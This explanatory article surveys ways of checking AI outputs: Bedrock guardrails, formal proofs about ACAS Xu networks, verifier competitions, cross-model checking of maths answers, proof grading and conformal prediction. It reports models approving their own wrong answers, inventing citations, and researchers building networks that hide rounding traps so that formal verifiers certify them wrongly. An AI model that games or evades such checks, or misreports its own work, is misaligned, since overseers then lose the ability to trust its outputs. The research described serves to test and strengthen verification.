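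In June 2026 AWS added an automatic way to reduce ambiguity, announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The system rewrites the descriptions of variables so that translations disagree less often. This should raise coverage, but a new description could also lead all three models to the same wrong reading. Subjective questions have no such remedy. In PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations*, Miller of AWS conceded that the method is a poor fit for tasks like writing an advertisement that is empathetic yet assertive.

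Exceptions cause trouble because people read a later clause as overriding an earlier one, while the solver applies all rules at once. Someone has to write each exception into the rule it limits. Otherwise the rules may contradict each other, as in the denied-boarding case, and the checker returns the verdict Impossible, which reveals the problem before anyone relies on the answer. Omitting an exception is more dangerous. Suppose an airline refuses refunds to passengers who were turned away and accepted a seat on the next flight, and the translation drops this clause. The remaining rules are consistent, so the checker will accept refunds for those passengers. AWS warns that language models used to prepare a document can drop exceptions, and tells customers to compare the result with the original.

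The system can't tell when a customer is lying. A Valid result means only that the answer follows if the stated facts are true. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker may return Valid. A company can add such a variable, but it still needs a trustworthy source for the value, such as its booking records for a refund.

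Greenlight, a newer AWS service available as a preview, avoids part of the translation problem by checking what an AI agent tries to do instead of what a chatbot writes. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight tests each call to an outside tool against approved rules and blocks any call that breaks them. Delta Air Lines plans to use the service. A tool call already has a name, fields and values, so no language model has to interpret a sentence before the check.

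A language model still drafts Greenlight's rules, and people have to approve them. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one. The proof also assumes that tools return correct results, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes that a finance department can set an exact limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

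## Proofs about the collision-avoidance networks of aircraft

Amazon's checker takes 5 to 15 seconds for each answer, and an aircraft on a collision course may not have that long. Engineers can instead try to prove in advance that a neural network gives acceptable answers for every input in some region. The aircraft can then use each answer immediately. Like a proof about an ordinary program, such a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down.

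The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. In 2017 its main version looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers feared was too large for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these prototypes to test a new program for proving properties of neural networks.

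### The advice and the properties

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice among the 45 networks depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

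Simulations had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every value between the ones tested. Because the inputs are physical quantities, Katz and colleagues could state requirements for whole ranges of them. One requirement applies when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or faster and the intruder at 960 or faster. In every such situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

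They wrote ten properties, seven of which appear here:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no verdict for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
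| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Holds |
| Large difference in height | Never a strong turn | 1 | No verdict |
| Large difference in height, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails |

The other three properties, each about a single network, also held. The last failure in the table was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. In that case the property was wrong, and only people who knew the system's purpose could recognise this.

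Even the proved properties guarantee less than they seem to. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet or pass in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about seven metres sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd message but doesn't show that the advice prevents a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work.

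### Bounds and cases

The networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the proofs work:

y = relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. Bound propagation passes the whole range of x through the network at once. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so their sum is at most 2.

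This bound is correct but too weak. The two ReLUs can't both return 1, because one is always 0 when the other is positive, but the calculation treats them as if they could vary independently. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network can do, but that they work well in practice.

The remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5:

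- For x from 0 to 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first ReLU returns 0. The second returns at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first at most 1, so again y ≤ 1.

Bound propagation is sound because the true output never exceeds the bound, but it is incomplete without splitting. Splitting can make it complete because fixing every ReLU as on or off turns the network into a linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the search would have found the counterexample x = 0, where y = 1.

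Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining the function's values at −1 and 1. The first ReLU is therefore at most x and the second at most 1 − x, so their sum is at most 1. In larger networks the gaps between such lines and the true function accumulate, so the best tools use both lines and splits.

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 cases, and the 300 in each ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases are impossible, and Reluplex avoids examining most of the rest. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs them step by step. It splits on a ReLU, treating the on and off cases separately, only after repairing it five times. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on the network's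 values often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Even so, the first property in the table took more than 1.5 million splits, and the running times for all ten properties add up to about ten days. Katz and colleagues also showed that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because any satisfiability problem, the kind that solvers for circuit design handle, can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. A method that was always fast for networks would therefore solve all those problems quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

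### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed in July. The ACAS Xu test now has 186 cases, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three tools settled every case within the 116-second limit, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases. In 2017, Reluplex averaged about 2.7 hours for each network on which it settled the first property.

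In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, and it received no penalties for wrong answers.

Other tools did receive such penalties. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, received 94 for wrong results or missing counterexamples. The competition also can't detect every error. If a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can run through the network. But a report that a property holds comes with no certificate, and the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count such a report as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

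On a test of small image-recognition networks, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the test's designers had removed the cases in which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other tests. Its 200 results may all be correct, but the score is weak evidence of that. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as holding.

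### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, each about small changes to one image. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

That ratio understates the gap, because language models are transformers, a design that is harder to analyse than VGG-16. The transformers in the test where ACT scored full marks had only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 cases in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

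The competition's language test, safeNLP, uses much smaller networks, with about 4,000 parameters each. They sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The test's designers generated variations of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This held in 418 of 1,080 cases. Even in those cases, the proof doesn't cover new paraphrases whose points lie outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

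Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One classifier of small photographs, trained to be easier to verify, gets 83.5% of its test images right, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same images. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the answers were right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. A wider network was 85.4% accurate, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3% of its answers and had not finished 14% of the searches after 1,000 seconds.

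### Proofs about exact numbers and networks that round

These proofs usually treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit number has room for 24 significant binary digits, so a computer can store 16,777,216 in this format but not 16,777,217. The calculation

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

therefore gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order matters too. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1 in both formats.

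Rounding errors can make the verification tool itself give wrong answers. Reluplex regularly measures its accumulated rounding error and corrects it if it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later presented an efficient way to find inputs that showed two other tools to be unsound.

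A tool that makes no such errors can still prove something about a network that differs from the one being run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed this by hiding a calculation like the one above inside a network that recognises handwritten digits. If the result was 0, the network gave wrong answers. It recognised 98.11% of the digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. With exact numbers the result is 1, so a proof that the network behaves well can be valid and still not apply to the 32-bit version. The researchers tested eight verification tools in ten configurations, and every one missed a hidden calculation of this kind.

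The researchers also built networks that react to the order of additions, which can depend on the software, the processor and even the number of images processed together. One such network, run with a common set-up on a graphics processor, got 0.11% of the digits right when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All the tools detected this trap, but they all missed a harder one, which adds 512 ones and then adds and subtracts a huge number. In that order the result is 512. If the huge number comes first, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0. None of the eight environments the researchers tried added the numbers in the dangerous order, but the proofs did not rule it out.

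These were deliberate traps, built by people who knew how the network would run. In a network trained in good faith, rounding normally changes the scores very slightly, which matters only when two scores are almost equal. If rounding changes each score by at most e, a tool can allow for this by requiring proof that the winning score leads by more than 2e. The trapped networks should fail this test, because their huge intermediate values make e large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem for certificates that rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

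Szász and colleagues prove that simple bound propagation is sound for the running network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, though they don't offer a finished repair. This guarantee requires a computer that always adds in the same order. If the order can vary, the tool has to find the worst one, which the researchers suspect is too hard in general. *TAO* (2025) notes that removing this variation from today's systems slows them down and takes engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value to the same number of decimal places and keeps rounding errors within known limits.

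Engineers could also verify the program that runs the network, as they do for other software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines this approach and reports that earlier attempts had mixed results. It illustrates the need for such verification with the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic the function never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

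The competition handles rounding by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives full points. Tools that reported the opposite also keep their points, so two contradictory answers about the same network can both count as correct.

### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians

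All the properties so far have the same form: if the inputs lie in a certain region, the outputs satisfy certain inequalities. This form works for networks whose inputs are distances, speeds or sensor readings. It doesn't work for a property like "the network recognises pedestrians", because someone would first have to define exactly which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why developers train networks for this task instead of writing a program that applies the definition directly.

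Researchers instead start from an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to the image don't affect the network's answer. In the competition's object-detection test, the network must still find the same object after any change within a fixed limit. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Such a region can contain a vast number of nearly identical images. If an image has 3,072 colour values and each can go up or down by one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. They all look alike to a person, and they generally don't include one with the same pedestrian one pixel further to the left. Another test allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind also shows only that the answer stays the same across the region, so a network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass whenever the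 original image shows one.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one test, a generator draws a car at a chosen distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that the error stays within a limit. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. This property is closer to what a driver cares about, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw. Researchers would still have to measure whether real cars look like those pictures.

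A proof that ACAS Xu prevents collisions would need a model of how both aircraft move, how quickly they respond and how wrong their sensors can be. Proposed proofs that general AI systems are safe would need a model of far more of the world.

### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators approve a system together with the process that produced it, so a proof about a network can be only part of the evidence. The European regulator, EASA, has published guidance for two levels of machine learning: systems that enhance what people can do, and systems that work with people as a team. EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. It also commissioned a two-year research project to find concrete ways to provide that evidence.

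SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a common standard for aircraft products that use AI. In August 2025 EUROCAE invited comments on a draft, which *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes as a "process standard" for developing and approving these products. The two bodies, whose joint committee began work in 2019, were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). American and European regulators had not yet settled on the same approach. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) found differences in their policies, guidance and verification methods, and suggested that the two approaches might have to coexist.

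The aerospace company Collins contributed a competition test that shows where proofs could be used. The networks in the test use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay within a given range, and others require it to change in the expected direction when the readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, and the property held in 45 of them. Collins regards such analysis as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. A company seeking approval would still have to show that the readings in service stay within the ranges the proofs cover.

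## Mathematical answers checked only by other models

People who ask a chatbot a mathematics question in ordinary words supply no formal statement for a checker to use, whereas engineers can write down the range of an aircraft's sensor readings. A language model can write the check for them. This takes little effort, and the check can be an exact program, but its reliability depends on how well the model understood the question.

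Suppose someone asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by both. The answer is 40. A model that leaves out the condition "but not by both" will answer 46. If the same model then writes a program to test its answer, it may leave out the condition again, and the program will run without errors and confirm the wrong answer. Errors that tend to occur together like this are called correlated errors.

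### What the 13.8% measures

*Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measured the problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math questions. When one model wrote both the solution and its checks, the "false acceptance rate" was 13.8%. It rose from 1.4% on the easiest of five levels to 30.8% on the hardest.

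A false acceptance rate is normally the share of wrong answers that pass, but these figures better fit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under the usual definition, a rate of 1.4% on the easiest problems would require at least 69 wrong answers, because one in 68 rounds to 1.5%. The solver, a small Alibaba model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B, would rarely make that many mistakes on those problems. The researchers' margin of error for the overall rate, 10.2% to 18.0%, also implies about 300 answers. The solver got about 77% of the problems right, so it would have needed some 1,300 attempts to produce 300 wrong answers.

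The definition makes a large difference to the user. If 13.8% of wrong answers passed, along with every right one, only about 4% of accepted answers would be wrong. On the more likely reading, nearly 14% of accepted answers are wrong, rising to almost a third at the hardest level.

The check achieved little. The odds that an answer was right were about 3.3 to 1 before the check and 6.2 to 1 among accepted answers, less than double. By the formula for imperfect checks, if it passed 90% of the right answers, it must also have passed about 47% of the wrong ones.

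*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives exact counts for a model with 70 billion parameters that checked its own answers:

| Problems | Right before the check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77% | 385 of 385 | 100 of 115 | 79% |
| AMC 2023 | 53% | 21 of 21 | 16 of 19 | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 23% | 6 of 7 | 19 of 23 | 24% |

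AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is harder. The model accepted nearly every answer, so its approval was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. A smaller model from the same series, with 8 billion parameters, was stricter. It solved only 59% of MATH-500 but rejected about two-thirds of its own wrong answers, so 79% of the answers it accepted were right, the same share as for the larger model.

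### A checker from another family

Alwani and Wang tried to make the check independent of the solution. They gave the problem, but not the solution, to a large model developed separately from the solver. This model wrote a program that tests a proposed answer using SymPy, a library for exact algebra. In the divisibility example, the program would accept 40 and reject 46 if it took the last four words into account. The researchers then discarded programs that failed a set of adversarial tests and required programs written by several models to agree.

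On 498 of the MATH-500 problems, this system accepted 171 answers (34.3%), and all 171 were right. The 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to 2.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 accepted answers without a mistake. The system also withheld more than half of the solver's right answers. A panel of models from five companies accepted 69 of 175 answers, and all 69 were right.

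Models from different families can still misread a question in the same way, because they learn from much of the same text. As with the repeated translations in Amazon's checker, their error rates therefore can't simply be multiplied.

The second model also has to be strong enough. *The Self-Verification Cliff* found that a stronger checker from another family improved the choice among a model's answers by 3.5 percentage points over the model's own choice, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), which covers 37 models and nine benchmarks, also found that checking across families works better than self-checking, and that the gains shrink as solver and checker become more alike.

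It is harder to show that models are especially bad at catching their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching mistakes in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch, so they may have been subtle. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models tested, called nearly every solution correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026), about questions on medical images, describes a way to tell these explanations apart. The checker sees only wrong answers and doesn't know which model produced them. The analysis adjusts for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each solver's errors are, then measures whether a model is still more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

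### Why agreement worked on old problems

Another popular check, which needs no second model, is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if most of the attempts agree. This seemed to work well on MATH-500, but Alwani and Wang found that it failed on problems published after the solver's training. The solver could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word, so it had evidently seen many of the problems before. Attempts that draw on the same memorised solution will agree and will usually be right.

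On AIME 2025, which the solver could not have seen, its accuracy was 10%. Accuracy that low would make agreement between attempts a poor sign that an answer is right, even if the rates of agreement on right and wrong answers stayed the same. Suppose most attempts agree on 80% of the questions where the model's answer is right and on 20% of those where it is wrong. At 77% accuracy, 93% of the agreed answers are right, but at 10% accuracy, only 31% are. A lack of memorized answers can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because AIME problems are also harder than most of those in MATH-500.

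The cross-family checker did better on new problems. Its coverage fell to between 3% and 12%, but the answers it accepted were still right. That is the right kind of caution, but the evidence is thin, because 12% of a collection of 125 new problems is only 15 answers, and 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. On the same collection, a neural network trained to grade solutions did equally well when it accepted the same number of answers, but a person can read the checker's programs and see what they test.

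### Proofs that only experts can grade

Checking the final answer can't show that the reasoning is valid, and many questions in research mathematics ask for a proof, so there is no number to check. Unless someone translates the proof into Lean, people have to read it to check it.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had kept secret. In the organisers' own trials, models produced confident proofs for all ten, and two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). During the public experiment that followed, OpenAI (2026) at first thought its proof for the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five of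 its other proofs were likely to be right. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues therefore made the next round more formal, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes. In June they ran four AI systems themselves and gave the resulting 39 proofs to 30 specialists. At least two specialists read each proof without knowing which system had produced it. The proofs often treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One relied on a false lemma, citing published papers that don't seem to contain it. Another was meant to prove that the answer to a question was no, when it is yes. But one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the specialists.

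By October the results were much better. The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts an average of at least 0.5 as a pass, which allows small errors that are easy to correct:

| System | Main models | Proofs that passed, of 10 problems |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
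| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Ten problems give only a rough estimate, since seven passes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Mathematicians had also already solved these problems, so the rates on open problems are probably lower.

ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls models many times and has them check its work, supports the case for mixing model families. It used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026) and passed two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. But it also used far more computation. First Proof (2026) puts the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, which is about $926 for each extra pass. The difference had been similar in June, when *ProofCouncil* (2026) reported 6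 passes out of 9 at about $350 per problem, against 4 out of 9 at $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. A more elaborate system doesn't always do better, though. MerLean, also built on GPT-6 Astra, passed fewer problems than the model alone.

### Can models replace the referees?

Specialists can't grade every proof that AI systems produce, so researchers increasingly use models to do the grading. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three runs of GPT-5.5 approve it. It cites comparisons with expert judgements to support using models as graders. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) refers to a study, QEDBench, in which model judges gave almost perfect marks to some demonstrably false derivations. In the FaithSieve tests, GPT-5.4 misjudged more than a quarter of the olympiad proofs.

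Checking a proof three times with the same model and taking the majority vote is less reliable than it seems. If each run accepts 20% of wrong proofs and the runs err independently, the majority will accept about 10% of them. If all three runs share a bias, such as a tendency to accept confident phrases like "by a standard argument", the figure rises towards 20%.

As with any imperfect check, a grader's approval also means less when the system it grades is weak. For example, all ten of Humanize's submissions were wrong, so any approval from a model grader would have been a mistake.

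Records of model grading can also overstate how often the graders agree. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which models from three families review each proof. In one case, a proof contained two false claims, and the Gemini and GPT reviewers rejected it for mathematical reasons. The Claude reviewer had crashed, but the software recorded the crash as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. Treating crashes as rejections is still the safe choice for avoiding false acceptances. Some model graders also do an easier job than the referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a model to grade its own system's attempts at the October problems, but the model only compared the stated results with the published answers and did not review the proofs.

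Human answer keys also contain errors, so a model that disagrees with one may be right, and it is harder to measure how good the best graders are. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) traces most of the apparent false negatives of stronger models to wrong labels in the data. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that in May an AI-assisted review by the research group Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, a well-known set of difficult problems.

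### Where checking stops helping

Strong models now make so few mistakes on ordinary exercises that a poor check can add more errors than it removes. *Grading the Graders* (2026) compares a language model that answers directly with a pipeline that splits each problem into parts and tests the results in SymPy. The model alone solved all 20 test problems in each of three runs, while the pipeline solved 16, 15 and 13. The SymPy checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the pipeline's success depended mainly on how well the model divided the problem.

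Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the check rejects 99 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Only one of the 892 accepted answers is wrong, but 92% of the rejected answers are right. A system that changes every rejected answer will therefore usually replace a right answer with something else. GPT-4 did this in the planning experiments when it criticised its own correct solutions.

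For familiar school and early university exercises, an unchecked answer from a current frontier model is a reasonable basis for homework help, a rough calculation or a first look at a problem. The three perfect runs don't establish 99% accuracy, because even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. Someone who needs at most one mistake in a thousand, or who will repeat the calculation for thousands of customers, needs a better reason to trust it. The October results don't support unchecked use for research proofs at all, since three of the ten proofs from the best single model failed.

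### Invented and missing citations

A proof can also contain factual errors unrelated to its logic. In the June round, referees found citation problems in 23 of the 39 submissions. In 12 of these, at least one citation was wrong, did not support the claim or referred to something that doesn't exist. Six of the 12 came from GPT-5.5 Pro. Other submissions omitted work they should have credited. Two systems solved a problem about folded paper strips by closely following an argument by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, even using his labels B, T, D and H, without citing his paper.

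By October, citations had improved, but the referees still considered them adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. Both systems could search the web. A logical checker would not catch most of these faults. Lean can confirm that a lemma follows from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether a 2014 paper contains the lemma or who thought of it first. Someone has to open the paper to check, though the task is simple enough that software can do much of it.

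The faults also affect how far a proof can be trusted. A reader who accepts a step because a published theorem supports it is assuming that the theorem exists and that its conditions are met. One of the June solutions, for example, cited a paper for a smooth construction, but the surfaces in that paper were less smooth than the argument needed. The referees could supply a later paper that filled the gap, but a reader without their knowledge could not have known whether the gap was fatal.

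### Confidence and the choice not to answer

A system without a sound checker can at least report a confidence level for each answer. Its confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

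Confidence is more useful when it varies. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 490 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 |

If the model answers every question, 21% of its answers are wrong. If it abstains (declines to answer) on the 200 questions in the last row, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate to about 9%. If it answers only when it is 98% confident, coverage is 50% and the error rate is 2%.

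How often a system should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In a simplified version of First Proof's October rules, a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. If a system's proof is correct with probability p, submitting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the system should submit whenever p is above 50%. A harsher penalty for wrong proofs would raise that threshold.

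Anthropic's system, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank, and three of its five submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and seven passed, so Siege's success rate was no higher even though it attempted half as many problems. Five submissions are too few to judge how well Siege chooses which problems to attempt, and each blank did save the referees from reading a doubtful proof. But abstaining lowers the error rate only if the system can recognise the questions it is likely to get wrong.

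### What conformal prediction promises

Calibration is something researchers measure, and it may not hold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides a proved guarantee even for a badly calibrated model. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with the promise that

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where the user chooses α, for example 10%.

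Suppose a model assigns a probability to each of four options. The user first runs it on 99 past questions with known answers and records the probability it gave the correct option each time. The user then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability is at least the threshold. If the threshold is 15% and the model assigns 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first three options.

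If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the probability the model assigns to its true option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, and if it is, it reaches the threshold. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to any neural network.

However, the promise applies to the average over many questions, not to each one. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard. If the sets contain the truth for 99% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones, the average is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%. The promise holds, but a user with a hard question has only slightly better than an even chance of getting a set that contains the truth. A procedure could also keep the promise by returning all four options for a random 90% of questions and an empty set for the rest, though its sets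 would give no information about which option is correct.

Small sets can be misleading too. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions receive a set with only one option, and that 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the true answer. The guarantee allows all 100 to be among those 300. Only two-thirds of the single answers would then be right, although a user would naturally trust them most.

Even the average success rate can fall when the mix of questions changes. If 80% of the questions are now hard and the model does as well as before on each kind, the sets contain the truth only 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 54% = 63% of the time. The fall would be worse if the model had memorised the old questions, as with much of MATH-500, because the threshold would then reflect its memory. Users often can't tell from the answers that this has happened. They need new questions with trusted answers to set a new threshold.

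Open-ended mathematics raises another difficulty, because the questions don't come with four options to choose from. A system can build its set from answers the model produced over several attempts, but if the right answer never appears among them for 20% of the questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. To reach 90%, the system has to include "none of these", which may be accurate but doesn't solve the mathematical problem.

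There are also very few graded research proofs to learn from. With n graded examples, the highest guarantee the method can give is n/(n + 1), unless it returns every possible answer. The ten problems in First Proof's October round would allow a guarantee of about 91%, and a 99% guarantee would require 99 graded problems of the same kind.

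## Neural weather forecasts and trust based on a record

First Proof's October round supplied ten graded problems. A weather service gets a new batch of graded forecasts every day by comparing its predictions with what happened. A long record of this kind can justify relying on a neural network whose answers nobody can check in advance.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 countries. On 25 February 2025 it began issuing official forecasts from a neural network, AIFS, alongside those from its physics model, the IFS. No checker accepts or rejects AIFS forecasts before their release, so AIFS forecasts are end-to-end neural answers.

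### Forty steps of six hours

Both models start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis. According to ECMWF (2025), the analysis combines a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and other sources. The IFS then uses the laws of physics to calculate how the weather will develop on a grid with points 9 km apart.

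AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and returns the state six hours from now, without solving those equations. It then repeats the process with this output as the new present, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. ECMWF puts the energy use at about a thousandth of the physics model's.

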